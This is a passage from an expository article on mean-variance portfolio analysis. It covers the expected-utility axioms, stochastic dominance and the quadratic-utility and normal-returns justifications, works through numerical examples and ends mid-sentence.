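# Quadratic utility and normal returns as justifications for mean-variance analysis, and the criticism of the mean-variance criterion

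## Mean-variance analysis and the standard of expected utility

Mean-variance analysis is a way of choosing between risky options, usually investments, by comparing the average and variance of their payoffs. The variance measures how widely the possible payoffs scatter around the average. A higher average makes an option more attractive, and a higher variance makes it less so. *Portfolio Selection*, by the economist Harry Markowitz (1952), brought the method into finance, where it became the basis of much portfolio management and of the capital asset pricing model, a widely taught formula for the return an asset should offer given its risk.

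Economists and statisticians mostly judge choices under risk by expected utility. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that a person whose preferences satisfy a few conditions must behave as if maximising the expected value of some utility function. None of those conditions involves variance, so justifying mean-variance analysis by this standard requires a further argument. The usual one is that ranking options by mean and variance agrees with ranking them by expected utility if utility is a quadratic function of wealth, or if every option has normally distributed payoffs.

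### Lotteries, utility and risk aversion

A lottery is a set of possible payoffs with known probabilities. Shares, bonds and portfolios are lotteries once somebody has attached probabilities to their possible payoffs. Von Neumann and Morgenstern took the probabilities to be objective chances, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* notes, but an investor usually has to supply them by judgement. Markowitz assumed only that investors act as if they held probability beliefs, and set aside how they form those beliefs.

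Suppose lottery A leaves its holder with total wealth of either 36 or 100 (in thousands of dollars), each with probability one half. Its mean is 68. Both outcomes are 32 away from the mean, so the variance (the average squared distance from the mean) is 32² = 1,024, and the standard deviation (the square root of the variance) is 32.

A utility function u assigns a number to each level of wealth, and the expected utility of a lottery is the probability-weighted average of those numbers. If u(x) = √x, the two payoffs of A have utilities 6 and 10, and the expected utility is 8. A sure 64 also has utility 8, so a person with this utility function values A as much as a sure 64. This amount is the lottery's certainty equivalent, and it is 4 less than the mean of 68. It is below the mean because the square root is concave. Each extra dollar adds less utility than the one before, so a fall from 68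 to 36 lowers utility by more than a rise from 68 to 100 raises it. Economists call a person risk averse if their utility function is increasing and concave.

How strongly such a person dislikes a gamble of fixed size depends on absolute risk aversion, −u″(x)/u′(x), where x is wealth. For square-root utility this is 1/(2x), which falls as wealth rises. With this utility function and a wealth of 68, a person will stake 32 at even money only if the chance of winning is above about 56 percent. At a wealth of 168, the threshold falls to about 52 percent. The second derivative is divided by u′ because the scale of utility is arbitrary. Multiplying u by a positive constant, or adding a constant to it, changes no choice and leaves the ratio unchanged.

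### The von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms

The conditions in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem concern preferences between lotteries.

- **Completeness.** Of any two lotteries, the person prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- **Transitivity.** A person who finds one lottery at least as good as a second, and the second at least as good as a third, finds the first at least as good as the third.
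- **Continuity.** If a lottery lies between a better one and a worse one, there is some probability of getting the better one, and otherwise the worse, that makes the gamble exactly as good as the one in the middle.
- **Independence.** A preference between two lotteries does not change if, with some fixed probability short of certainty, the person will receive a third lottery instead of whichever one was chosen.

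*Mean–Variance and Expected Utility* (Johnstone and Lindley, 2013) lists a fifth axiom, that a person who prefers one lottery to another also wants a higher chance of getting the preferred one, but this follows from the independence axiom.

The proof builds the utility function from the person's own choices. Let 100 be the best payoff under consideration and 36 the worst. By continuity, for every payoff in between there is a probability p such that the person is indifferent between that payoff for certain and a gamble that pays 100 with probability p and 36 otherwise. Let p be the utility of the payoff. (For someone with square-root utility, the p for 64 is one half.) By independence, we can then replace each payoff in a lottery with its equivalent gamble without changing how good the lottery is. This reduces the lottery to a single gamble between 100 and 36, and its overall chance of paying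 100 is the average of the p's. The person prefers the lottery with the higher overall chance, which is its expected utility. Conversely, anyone who maximises expected utility satisfies the axioms.

The person's own preferences determine what counts as "best" and "worst" in this construction, and the axioms do not require anyone to prefer more money to less. Someone who would rather have 50 than either 40 or 60 can satisfy all four axioms. Johnstone and Lindley point out that the preference for more is a separate assumption, that u increases with wealth. This assumption is easy to overlook because most familiar utility functions satisfy it, but quadratic utility does not satisfy it everywhere.

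### The mean-variance rule and mean-variance functions

The phrase "mean-variance analysis" covers two things that need different defences. One is the mean-variance rule, which ranks one lottery above another if its mean is at least as high and its variance no higher, with at least one of the two strictly better. Suppose lottery B pays 48 or 112 with equal chances, and lottery C pays 52 or 84 with equal chances. B has a mean of 80 and a variance of 1,024, while C has a mean of 68 and a variance of 256. Both therefore rank above A. The rule does not rank B against C, because B has the higher mean and C the lower variance. This partial ranking is useful for discarding options, and those that remain form the efficient set. Markowitz proposed to compute this set and let the investor pick from it.

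A mean-variance function goes further and scores every lottery by a formula in its mean and variance, so that any two lotteries can be compared. The mean minus 1/256 of the variance, for instance, gives A a score of 64, C 67 and B 76. *Mean-Variance Utility* (2015), a paper on the axioms behind these functions, begins with a strong assumption that they all share, that lotteries with the same mean and variance are equally desirable. A lottery that pays 132 with probability 0.2 and 52 otherwise has a mean of 68 and a variance of 1,024. So does its mirror image, which pays 4 with probability 0.2 and 84 otherwise. Every mean-variance function gives the two the same score, but the square-root person values the first at about 65 and the second, which has a one-in-five chance of paying only 4, at about 60.

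No mean-variance function can therefore reproduce the square-root person's preferences over all lotteries, so the sensible question is for which lotteries and which people agreement is possible. A mean-variance function is consistent with expected utility on a given class of lotteries if there is some utility function whose expected value ranks every pair in the class in the same way. Johnstone and Lindley use this standard when they ask for a mean-variance framework that ranks a given set of distributions identically. The mean-variance rule is consistent with expected utility if, whenever it ranks one lottery above another, everyone in some stated group, normally everyone with increasing and concave utility, finds the first at least as good. A mean-variance function thus needs to agree with only one utility function, while the rule fails if even one person in the group disagrees with it.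 When the rule meets its standard, investors can discard the lotteries it eliminates without knowing their own utility functions.

### Probability mixtures and portfolio blends

Lotteries can be combined in two ways, and much of the argument about mean-variance analysis depends on distinguishing them. A probability mixture picks one of several lotteries at random and pays what that lottery pays. A portfolio blend holds part of each lottery and pays the weighted sum of their payoffs. For example, an even mixture of two certain payoffs, 36 and 100, is lottery A, which pays either amount with equal probability. An even blend of them pays 68 for certain. Both have a mean of 68, but the variance is 1,024 for the mixture and zero for the blend.

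To find the variance of a mixture in general, let it pick lottery 1, with mean μ₁ and variance σ₁², with probability α, and lottery 2, with mean μ₂ and variance σ₂², with probability 1 − α. The mean of the mixture is simply αμ₁ + (1 − α)μ₂. The variance of any lottery equals the average of its squared payoff minus the square of its mean, so the average squared payoff of lottery 1 is μ₁² + σ₁², and that of the mixture is

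α(μ₁² + σ₁²) + (1 − α)(μ₂² + σ₂²).

Subtracting the square of the mixture's mean, and collecting the terms in μ₁ and μ₂, gives

variance of the mixture = ασ₁² + (1 − α)σ₂² + α(1 − α)(μ₁ − μ₂)².

The first two terms add up to the average of the two variances. The third comes from the difference between the means, which adds to the variance because one does not know which lottery one will get. With the sure 36 and the sure 100, both variances are zero, so only the third term remains, ¼ × 64² = 1,024. Johnstone and Lindley note that the formula does not require the payoffs to be independent.

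Mixtures arise in practice even though nobody trades explicit mixtures of shares on a stock exchange. Johnstone and Lindley give the example of a firm whose cash flows have one distribution if it wins a lawsuit and another if it loses. Markowitz (2012), in *Topics in Applied Investment Management*, splits variance in the same way for an investor who is unsure which of several hypotheses about returns is true. The total variance is the average of the variances under each hypothesis plus the variance of the mean returns across hypotheses.

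The variance of a blend obeys a different formula. With a share w in the first asset it is

w²σ₁² + (1 − w)²σ₂² + 2w(1 − w)σ₁₂,

where σ₁₂ is the covariance, a measure of how far the two payoffs move together. Here the gap between the means plays no part and the covariance does. Markowitz observed that a blend of two portfolios with equal variance never has a higher variance than they have, and has a lower one unless their returns are perfectly correlated. With mixtures it is the other way round. An even mixture of two lotteries with equal variance never has a lower variance, and has a higher one whenever their means differ.

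Unlike diversification, which involves blends, the independence axiom concerns mixtures. It implies that a person who is indifferent between two lotteries must also be indifferent between either of them and any mixture of the two. Johnstone and Lindley call this Buridan's axiom, after the fable of the ass that starved between two bales of hay. This gives a quick test of a mean-variance function. Under the formula above, mean minus 1/256 of the variance, lottery A and a sure 64 both score 64. Their even mixture has a mean of 66 and a variance of 512 + 4 = 516, so it scores about 63.98. Even this small shortfall means that the function cannot agree with expected utility on any class of lotteries that contains all three.

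### First- and second-order stochastic dominance

One can also rank lotteries by their whole distributions while assuming very little about the person choosing. Johnstone and Lindley credit the conditions for this ranking to Hadar and Russell (1969) and, independently, Hanoch and Levy (1969). The conditions use a lottery's cumulative distribution, which gives for each level x the probability that the lottery pays x or less.

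One lottery has first-order stochastic dominance over another if its cumulative probability is no higher at any level of wealth and lower at some. Its chance of exceeding any given level is then at least as high, so everyone who prefers more money finds it at least as good. A lottery has second-order stochastic dominance over another if the area under its cumulative distribution, added up from the left, is no larger at any level of wealth and smaller at some. Everyone with increasing and concave utility then finds it at least as good. The table applies both tests to A (36 or 100), B (48 or 112) and C (52 or 84).

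| Wealth level x | Chance of x or less: A | B | C | Area up to x: A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 48 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| 52 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| 84 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 24 | 18 | 16 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 32 | 26 | 32 |
| 112 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 44 | 32 | 44 |

B first-order dominates A because its cumulative probability is never higher than A's. C does not first-order dominate A, because C is certain to pay 84 or less while A has an even chance of paying more. But C does second-order dominate A, because the area under its cumulative distribution never exceeds A's. Neither test ranks B against C. A person with square-root utility prefers B, and someone who gets no value from wealth beyond 52 prefers C.

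*Utility spanning and the Ordered Mean Difference Envelope* (Bowden, 2003) uses the fact that the area up to x in the area test equals the expected shortfall below x, which is the average amount by which the payoff falls short of x, counting zero when it does not. (Lottery A falls short of 84 by 48 half the time, which gives the 24 in the table.) A person whose utility rises in a straight line up to x and is flat from there on cares only about this shortfall. Bowden shows that, under mild conditions, the expected value of any smooth, increasing and concave utility function is a constant plus a weighted sum of the expected values of these kinked functions, with weights proportional to −u″(x). So if one lottery's expected shortfall is no larger than another's at every x, the first is at least as good for everyone with such a utility function.

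The mean-variance rule is therefore consistent with expected utility, for risk-averse people in general, on exactly those classes of lotteries where each of its rankings is also a case of second-order dominance. The rule and second-order dominance agree completely on A, B and C, but they need not agree on other lotteries. Johnstone and Lindley report Liu's (2004) proof that no set of conditions on the first few moments of two lotteries (mean, variance, skewness and so on) is sufficient to establish dominance.

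### How the method and its two justifications arose

The Italian probability theorist Bruno de Finetti had a formal mean-variance model in 1940, but it went largely unnoticed outside Italy, and the method spread from Markowitz's work. Markowitz's 1952 article starts from the older rule that an investor should maximise expected return. Such an investor puts everything into the security with the highest expected return, and never has a reason to prefer a diversified portfolio to every undiversified one. Markowitz rejected the rule because diversification is "both observed and sensible". Penalising variance makes diversification worthwhile and favours spreading investments across industries. A portfolio of sixty railway securities is less well diversified than one of similar value divided among railways, utilities, mining and manufacturing, because firms in one industry tend to do badly at the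 same time.

The article recommends the rule as a reasonable working maxim for institutions that like yield, dislike risk and want to avoid gambling, without appealing to the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms. It concedes that an investor who also cares about the skewness of returns would accept some fair bets that a mean-variance investor always refuses.

James Tobin made the link to expected utility in *Liquidity Preference as Behavior Towards Risk* (1958), a paper on why anyone holds cash, which pays no interest, when government bonds do. (In his Nobel lecture, Tobin named a 1935 article by John Hicks as an inspiration.) In his model, an investor divides a sum between cash and consols, which are bonds that pay interest forever. The expected return and standard deviation both rise in proportion to the share in consols. Tobin drew indifference curves between expected return and standard deviation,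 then admitted that such curves "do not necessarily exist". He offered two "alternative rationalizations" of them. The investor might consider only distributions from a two-parameter family, such as the normal, so that the mean and standard deviation determine the whole distribution. Or the investor might have quadratic utility, provided that no possible return is so high that utility would be falling.

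In his 1959 book, Markowitz accepted the expected utility axioms and argued, without assuming quadratic utility or normal returns, that a function of mean and variance approximates expected utility when returns are not too spread out. He put this argument at the back because he feared that no money manager would read a book that began with axioms, and he later said that hardly anyone in finance knows it. Tobin's two conditions remained the standard justification, which Bowden calls the "conventional wisdom". Whelan (2026), in *A Simple Expected-Utility Foundation for Mean-Variance Portfolio Choice*, still lists quadratic utility and a generalised form of normality among the three assumptions on which existing derivations rely. The third is that risky assets earn almost nothing more on average than safe ones.

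## The case from quadratic utility

The justification from quadratic utility makes no assumption about the shape of a lottery's distribution. It covers skewed lotteries, lotteries with only two payoffs and probability mixtures, provided the variance is finite. Johnstone and Lindley write every risk-averse quadratic utility function as

u(x) = 2ax − x², with a > 0.

Because the scale of utility is arbitrary, a alone determines the person's preferences. Utility rises with wealth until x = a, the satiation point, and falls after that.

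### Expected utility as a function of mean and variance

Let a lottery have mean μ and variance σ². The average of 2ax is 2aμ, and the average of x² is μ² + σ², so

expected utility = 2aμ − (μ² + σ²) = a² − [(a − μ)² + σ²].

The expression in square brackets has a geometric meaning. On a graph with the standard deviation σ on the horizontal axis and the mean μ on the vertical axis, it is the squared distance from the lottery to the point (0, a). Lotteries at the same distance from that point are equally good, so the indifference curves are circles centred on it, and shorter distances are better. A sure amount c has no variance and lies a − c below the centre. The certainty equivalent of a lottery is therefore

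a − √((a − μ)² + σ²).

A person with a = 140 faces lottery B, which pays 48 or 112 with equal chances and so has a mean of 80 and a standard deviation of 32. B's distance from the centre is √(60² + 32²) = 68, so B is worth a sure 140 − 68 = 72. An even mixture of B and a sure 72 has a mean of 76 and a variance of 512 + 16 = 528. Its squared distance from the centre is 64² + 528 = 4,624, or 68², so the mixture is exactly as good as B or the sure 72, as the independence axiom requires. The function "mean minus 1/256 of the variance" narrowly failed the same test.

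That failure matters because textbooks often give investors a function of this second kind, the mean minus a constant times the variance, and defend it with quadratic utility. Whelan (2026), in *Expected Utility Maximization and the Optimal Portfolio of Risky Assets*, calls the defence "only partially correct". With quadratic utility, the weight on variance rises with the mean. Along an indifference curve, a small increase in variance is offset by an increase in the mean 1/(2(a − μ)) times as large. For the person with a = 140, the weight is 1/144 at a mean of 68 and 1/120 at a mean of 80.

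The varying weight complicates the choice of a portfolio. Suppose an investor with wealth w divides it between a safe asset, which turns each dollar into R dollars, and a risky asset whose return exceeds the safe return by m on average, with standard deviation s. Whelan's condition for the best portfolio, written for one risky asset, is

amount in the risky asset = (a − expected final wealth) × m/s².

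Expected final wealth itself depends on the amount invested. Solving for that amount gives

amount in the risky asset = (a − wR) × m/(s² + m²).

With several risky assets, the investor holds them in the same proportions as an investor who puts a constant weight on variance, and only the total amount differs. Whelan notes that Bodnar, Parolya and Schmid (2015) had reached an equivalent formula for the last period of a longer investment problem. Quadratic utility therefore supports the standard advice on which mix of risky assets to hold, but not the textbook formula for how much to hold.

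### Why the utility function has to be quadratic

The converse also holds. If a mean-variance function agrees with expected utility on all lotteries over some range of payoffs, the utility function must be quadratic on that range. A comparison of two lotteries is enough to show why. One pays 40 with probability ¼ and 80 with probability ¾. The other pays 60 with probability ¾ and 100 with probability ¼. Both have a mean of 70 and a variance of 300, so every mean-variance function gives them the same score. Their expected utilities are equal only if

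u(100) − 3u(80) + 3u(60) − u(40) = 0.

This equation means that as the payoff rises from 40 to 60, 80 and 100, the gain in utility shrinks by the same amount from each step to the next. The same is true for any starting point and step size. Marginal utility must therefore fall in a straight line, which makes a continuous utility function quadratic. (It could also be linear, but then variance would not matter.) A ceiling on payoffs would not avoid this conclusion, because the argument applies within any range, however narrow, so the shapes of the lotteries would have to be restricted instead.

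Johnstone and Lindley credit the idea to Markowitz's 1959 book. They also find it in Hanoch and Levy's *Efficient Portfolio Selection with Quadratic and Cubic Utility* (1970) and Marshall Sarnat's *A Note on the Implications of Quadratic Utility for Portfolio Theory* (1974). Both papers observe that only quadratic utility reduces expected utility to a function of the first two moments. The economist David Baron (1977) used the result to answer an attack on mean-variance analysis by the insurance theorist Karl Borch.

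### The proof from Buridan's axiom

Johnstone and Lindley also give a proof that does not begin with a utility function. They suppose that a person scores lotteries by some function of the mean and standard deviation, and they impose two conditions. First, the score changes continuously, rises with the mean and falls with the standard deviation, and a large enough rise in the mean can offset any rise in the standard deviation. Second, a person who is indifferent between two lotteries is also indifferent between either one and any mixture of the two, which is called Buridan's axiom.

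Start with a sure 72. A lottery with the same mean and a standard deviation of 32 is worse, but by the first condition some higher mean makes up for the risk. Suppose that this mean is 80. Now mix the two, giving the sure 72 a probability of α. The formulas for mixtures give

mean = 72α + 80(1 − α)

variance = 1,024(1 − α) + 64α(1 − α).

By Buridan's axiom, all these mixtures are as good as a sure 72, so they lie on one indifference curve. To find its shape, let t be the amount by which the mean exceeds 72. Then 1 − α = t/8 and α = 1 − t/8, and the variance becomes 128t + 8t − t², or 136t − t². Rearranging gives

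variance + (t − 68)² = 68².

This is a circle of radius 68 whose centre lies 68 above the sure payoff, at a mean of 140. With general numbers, a sure μ₀ and an equally good lottery with mean μ₁ and standard deviation σ₁, the radius is

ρ = ½[σ₁²/(μ₁ − μ₀) + (μ₁ − μ₀)],

and the centre is at μ₀ + ρ.

So far the mixtures cover only the arc between standard deviations of 0 and 32. Some lottery with a standard deviation of 50 is also as good as a sure 72, and its mixtures with the sure 72 trace a circle too. Where that circle passes through a standard deviation of 32, its mean must be 80, because the score rises with the mean and so only one mean there can be as good as a sure 72. It is therefore the same circle as before, and the new lottery has a mean of about 93.9. Repeating this for every standard deviation up to 68 completes a quarter of the circle. The upper half is excluded because each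 point on it has a higher mean than the point directly below it on the lower half, and so is better than a sure 72.

No lottery with a standard deviation above 68 can be as good as a sure 72, because its mixtures with the sure 72 would trace a larger circle and give a second, lower mean at a standard deviation of 32. Johnstone and Lindley use this to construct two lotteries that the person cannot rank. Let D have a mean of 140 and a standard deviation of 68, which puts it at the end of the quarter circle and makes it as good as a sure 72. Let K have a mean of 150 and a standard deviation of 70. If D is better than K, lowering K's standard deviation to 68 would make K better than D, so K would be exactly as good as D at some standard deviation above 68. If K is better than D, lowering K's mean to 140 would make K worse than D, so K would be exactly as good as D at some mean in between. K and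 D cannot be equally good either, because K's own standard deviation is above 68. Each case would require a lottery with a standard deviation above 68 that is as good as a sure 72, which is impossible.

So no mean-variance function can satisfy both conditions for all lotteries. Johnstone and Lindley conclude that lotteries with means above the centre of the circles must be left out, and for the rest the curves look like those of quadratic utility.

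The full independence axiom makes all the circles share a centre, which Buridan's axiom alone does not do. Suppose the sure 72 and the equally good lottery B are each mixed evenly with a sure 40. By independence, the two mixtures are also equally good. The first has a mean of 56 and a variance of 256, and the second has a mean of 60 and a variance of 912. Only one circle centred on the vertical axis passes through both, and its centre is again at 140. For anyone who ranks all lotteries by mean and variance in keeping with the axioms, a single indifference judgement thus settles every other choice. Such a person who is indifferent between B and a sure 72 must value lottery A (36 or 100 with equal chances) at about 61.2 and lottery C (52 or 84 with equal chances) at about 66.2.

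Johnstone and Lindley reach the converse by another route in an earlier paper, *Elementary proof that mean-variance implies quadratic utility* (2011). They describe the existing proof as dependent on Buridan's axiom and offer a stronger one that neither uses nor contradicts it. A mean-variance investor therefore cannot avoid the conclusion by declining to consider mixtures.

### Payoffs beyond the satiation point

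Quadratic utility is hard to accept for payoffs above a, where more money makes the person worse off. The proof from Buridan's axiom excludes only lotteries with means above a, and Johnstone and Lindley remark that textbooks often state the restriction in that form. It is too weak. Let a be 100, and compare two lotteries decided by the same coin toss:

| Lottery | Heads | Tails | Mean | Standard deviation | Squared distance from (0, 100) |
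|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 110 | 20 | 65 | 45 | 35² + 45² = 3,250 |
| Second | 140 | 30 | 85 | 55 | 15² + 55² = 3,250 |

Both means are well below 100. The second lottery pays more whichever way the coin falls, yet the quadratic investor is indifferent between the two. If the second lottery's higher payoff rises from 140 to 145, the investor prefers the first lottery. Quadratic utility rules out such choices only if no possible payoff exceeds a. Johnstone and Lindley explain that this restriction could not be seen from the axioms in the proof, because they are stated in terms of means and standard deviations, not payoffs. Baron relied on the same restriction in his answer to Borch, whose examples of absurd indifference always include a payoff above a.

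Expected utility maximisers with quadratic utility make the same mistakes when they work directly from u(x), so the mistakes come from the utility function, not from translating it into means and variances. Restricting payoffs removes the problem, but normally distributed payoffs can never satisfy the restriction, because a normal distribution has no upper limit. Johnstone and Lindley add that the restriction excludes lotteries with high payoffs, which may be the ones that interest an investor most.

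A larger a loosens the restriction but also lowers risk aversion. The first derivative of u is 2(a − x) and the second is −2, so absolute risk aversion is 1/(a − x). If someone with wealth of 80 has any chance of doubling it, a must be at least 160 for utility to keep rising over the whole range of payoffs. Absolute risk aversion at 80 can then be no more than 1/80, which is its value for logarithmic utility, u(x) = log x, at the same wealth. Quadratic utility that meets this condition cannot represent anyone more risk-averse than that.

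A large a is even less help to an investor who can borrow freely, because such an investor responds to a higher a by taking more risk. Dividing the first portfolio condition above by the standard deviation of final wealth gives

(a − expected final wealth) / (standard deviation of final wealth) = s/m.

The right-hand side is the reciprocal of the Sharpe ratio m/s, the average return in excess of the safe return per unit of standard deviation. It does not contain a, so at the best portfolio the satiation point lies the same number of standard deviations above expected wealth whatever the value of a. In monthly data on American shares and government bonds from 1926 to 2026, Whelan finds a squared Sharpe ratio of about 0.028 for the best mix. The ratio is therefore about 0.17, and satiation is about six standard deviations above expected wealth, far enough to ignore for most purposes. For an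 investor who chooses once a year, the ratio is roughly 0.58 if monthly returns are independent, and satiation is only about 1.7 standard deviations above expected wealth. If annual returns are normal, wealth would pass the satiation point in about one year in 24.

An older estimate was more damaging. Sarnat reports that Wippern used a market model to measure the range over which quadratic investors would still want more money, and found that marginal utility became negative "as little as 1.3 standard deviations from the expected return". A normally distributed return is at least that far above its mean about one time in ten. Wippern concluded that the market model, or the mean-variance theory behind it, had implausible properties. The portfolio condition suggests that the seriousness of the problem depends heavily on the horizon, so neither this figure nor the reassuring monthly one holds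 for every investor.

### Risk aversion that rises with wealth

Even when every payoff is below a, absolute risk aversion of 1/(a − x) rises as wealth approaches a. Take a = 100 and a gamble that adds or subtracts 10 with equal chances. By the formula for the certainty equivalent, a person with wealth w would pay up to

√((100 − w)² + 10²) − (100 − w)

to avoid it. The table compares this premium with the premium for someone with square-root utility.

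| Wealth | Quadratic utility, a = 100 | Square-root utility |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.62 | 1.34 |
| 80 | 2.36 | 0.31 |

With quadratic utility, someone with a wealth of 80 would pay nearly four times as much to avoid the gamble as someone with 20, even though the gamble puts only an eighth of the richer person's wealth at stake, compared with half of the poorer person's.

Just as oddly, the investor puts less money into the risky asset as wealth rises. Suppose the safe return is zero and the risky asset returns 5 percent more on average, with a standard deviation of 20 percent. By the second portfolio formula, an investor with a = 100 and wealth of 20 borrows 74 to put about 94 into the risky asset. With wealth of 80, the same investor puts in only about 24. In both cases the satiation point is four standard deviations above expected wealth, so the investor behaves this way even when wealth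 is very unlikely to pass that point.

John Pratt and Kenneth Arrow, who developed the measure of absolute risk aversion in the 1960s, made this the leading objection to quadratic utility. According to Sarnat, they showed that quadratic utility implies less risk-taking as wealth increases, which "contradicts everyday experience". By 1974 Sarnat thought the defects were so well known that one might have expected economists to have dropped the function. Everyday experience is weaker evidence than measured risk attitudes, but the pattern in the table would be hard to defend even as advice. One could choose a new value of a whenever wealth changes substantially, but that gives up the claim that the person has quadratic utility and uses the function only as a local approximation to some other one.

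Bowden lists the further objection that people surely do not feel the same way about high returns as about low ones. An investor with a = 140 is indifferent between the two mirror-image lotteries that the square-root investor valued differently (132 with probability 0.2 and 52 otherwise, against 4 with probability 0.2 and 84 otherwise). Each is worth about 61.2 to this investor, although the first offers a chance of a large gain and the second a chance of near ruin.

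This objection and Arrow and Pratt's have a common source. The derivative of absolute risk aversion, −u″/u′, is

[(u″)² − u′u‴] / (u′)².

For risk aversion to fall as wealth rises, the third derivative u‴ must be positive and large enough to outweigh the first term. A positive u‴ also makes a person prefer lotteries whose rare outcomes are large gains rather than large losses. Quadratic utility has u‴ = 0 for every choice of a, so risk aversion must rise with wealth and skewness cannot affect expected utility.

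### A stronger rule for quadratic investors

If investors do have quadratic utility, despite these objections, then no investor whose a is at or above the higher mean disagrees with any of the mean-variance rule's rankings. But the rule does not rank many pairs of lotteries on which all such investors agree.

Let option 1 have the higher mean, μ₁ > μ₂, and write v₁ and v₂ for the variances. Comparing the two expected utilities shows that an investor prefers option 1 if

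(μ₁ − μ₂)(2a − μ₁ − μ₂) > v₁ − v₂.

The left-hand side increases with a. If a is at least μ₁, the second bracket is at least μ₁ − μ₂, so every such investor finds option 1 at least as good if

(μ₁ − μ₂)² ≥ v₁ − v₂.

If the inequality fails, an investor with a = μ₁ prefers option 2, so this is the strongest rule on which the whole group agrees. For example, if option 1 has mean 12 and standard deviation 5, and option 2 has mean 6 and standard deviation 3, the mean-variance rule does not rank them. The stronger rule places option 1 above option 2, since (12 − 6)² = 36 exceeds 25 − 9 = 16, and removes option 2 from the efficient set.

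Johnstone and Lindley credit a rule of this kind to Levy and Sarnat (1972), but they print it with the squared difference between the standard deviations, (σ₁ − σ₂)², instead of the difference between the variances. This version is wrong. Suppose option 1 pays 13 with probability 25/26 and otherwise loses 13, so its mean is 12 and its standard deviation is 5. Option 2 pays 6 or 12 with equal chances, so its mean is 9 and its standard deviation is 3. By the printed condition, option 1 is better, because the squared difference between the means, 3², exceeds (5 − 3)² = 2². But an investor with a = 13, whose utility rises over all these payoffs, prefers option 2, because its squared distance from the centre is 4² + 3² = 25, against 1² + 5² = 26 for option 1. The correct condition does not rank the pair, because the squared difference between the means, 9, is less than the difference between the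 variances, 16.

The stronger rule's effect depends on the choices available. It ranks a risky option above a sure payoff only if the option's mean exceeds that payoff by at least one standard deviation. It therefore removes no blends of a safe asset and one risky portfolio unless the portfolio's Sharpe ratio is at least 1, which is several times the monthly ratio in Whelan's data.

The rule becomes stronger still if we require a to be at least as high as the largest possible payoff, so that utility keeps rising. We can then replace a with that payoff in the first inequality. Lotteries B and C have means of 80 and 68 and variances of 1,024 and 256, and the largest payoff in either is 112. The left-hand side is 12 × (224 − 148) = 912, which exceeds the variance difference of 768. So every quadratic investor whose utility rises up to 112 prefers B to C. Second-order dominance leaves the pair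 unranked because it also allows for people whose marginal utility drops abruptly to zero at 52, while quadratic utility requires marginal utility to fall in a straight line.

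## The case from normally distributed lotteries

The justification from normality restricts the lotteries but hardly restricts the person's utility function. The mean and standard deviation completely determine a normal distribution, the symmetric bell curve, so nobody has a reason to prefer one normal lottery to another with the same mean and standard deviation. Normality also rules out the mirror-image lotteries of the earlier sections.

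This shows only that expected utility is some function of the mean and the standard deviation. A defence of mean-variance analysis also has to show that expected utility rises with the mean and falls with the standard deviation.

### Expected utility of a normal lottery

Tobin wrote each payoff as

x = μ + σz,

where z has a mean of 0, a standard deviation of 1 and the same distribution for every lottery. In the normal case z is a standard normal variable. Expected utility is then

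V(μ, σ) = the average of u(μ + σz) over all values of z.

Raising μ adds the same amount to the payoff at every z, so V rises with μ for anyone who prefers more money. Raising σ increases the payoffs above the mean and reduces those below it, and its effect on V is the average of z × u′(μ + σz). For every positive z there is an equally likely −z, where the payoff falls by as much as it rises at z. If utility is concave, a dollar matters more at −z because the payoff there is lower. The loss outweighs the gain in every such pair, so V falls as σ rises. The only assumptions about utility are that u is increasing and concave and that V is finite.

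Tobin also worked out how the indifference curves bend. If two lotteries are equally good, a third whose mean and standard deviation are halfway between theirs is better. At each z, the third lottery pays the midpoint of what the other two pay, and with concave utility the utility of the midpoint is higher than the average utility of the two payoffs. On a graph with the standard deviation on the horizontal axis, the curves therefore slope upwards and get steeper. Wong (2006) reaches the same result in *Stochastic Dominance Theory for Location-Scale Family* by differentiating the curve twice. Tobin called investors with such curves "diversifiers" and contrasted them with "plungers", whose curves are straight or bend the other way, and who put everything into either cash or bonds. Risk-averse people who maximise expected utility are never plungers in this sense.

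The curves are also flat where the standard deviation is zero, because the gains and losses from a very small risk almost cancel. An investor with a smooth utility function will therefore put some money into any risky asset that returns more on average than the safe one.

### The exponential case

V takes a simple form when utility is exponential, u(x) = 1 − e^(−kx) with k > 0. The first derivative of u is ke^(−kx) and the second is −k²e^(−kx), so absolute risk aversion is k at every level of wealth.

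To find expected utility we need the average of e^(−kμ − kσz). The density of z is proportional to e^(−z²/2), and multiplying the two adds their exponents:

−kμ − kσz − z²/2 = −kμ + k²σ²/2 − (z + kσ)²/2.

The last term belongs to a normal density whose centre is at −kσ instead of 0. The area under that density is still 1, so the average is e^(−kμ + k²σ²/2). A sure amount c would give e^(−kc). Equating the two exponents gives

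certainty equivalent = μ − kσ²/2.

This is the textbook formula that quadratic utility could not support. Setting k = 1/128 gives the function "mean minus 1/256 of the variance", which failed the independence test in the first section because the test applied it to a two-payoff lottery and a mixture, neither of which is normal.

Johnstone and Lindley note that the indifference curves are straight lines when mean is plotted against variance. When mean is plotted against standard deviation, they are parabolas, whereas quadratic utility gave circles. The two results are compatible because the parabolas apply only to normal lotteries, while the proof that led to circles assumed that the person ranks every lottery, including every mixture, by mean and standard deviation.

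The difference shows up in how much an investor puts at risk. If a risky asset returns m more than the safe asset on average, with standard deviation s, maximising the certainty equivalent gives

amount in the risky asset = m/(ks²).

The amount invested in the risky asset does not depend on wealth. With an excess return of 5 percent and a standard deviation of 20 percent, an investor with k = 1/40 invests 50 whether their wealth is 20 or 80, whereas the quadratic investor in the last section cut the amount from about 94 to about 24 over that range. The constant amount, which may still seem too rigid, comes from exponential utility rather than from normality. The sum of two exponential utility functions with different values of k, for example, has risk aversion that falls as wealth rises, and its expected value for a normal lottery is just as easy to calculate. Arrow and Pratt's objection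 to quadratic utility therefore does not apply to the case from normal lotteries.

### The mean-variance rule and second-order dominance

Since V rises with μ and falls with σ, every risk-averse person accepts each ranking that the mean-variance rule makes among normal lotteries. The exponential formula also shows that they agree on nothing further. Suppose one lottery has both the higher mean and the higher variance. Someone with exponential utility prefers it if

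k < 2 × (difference in means)/(difference in variances),

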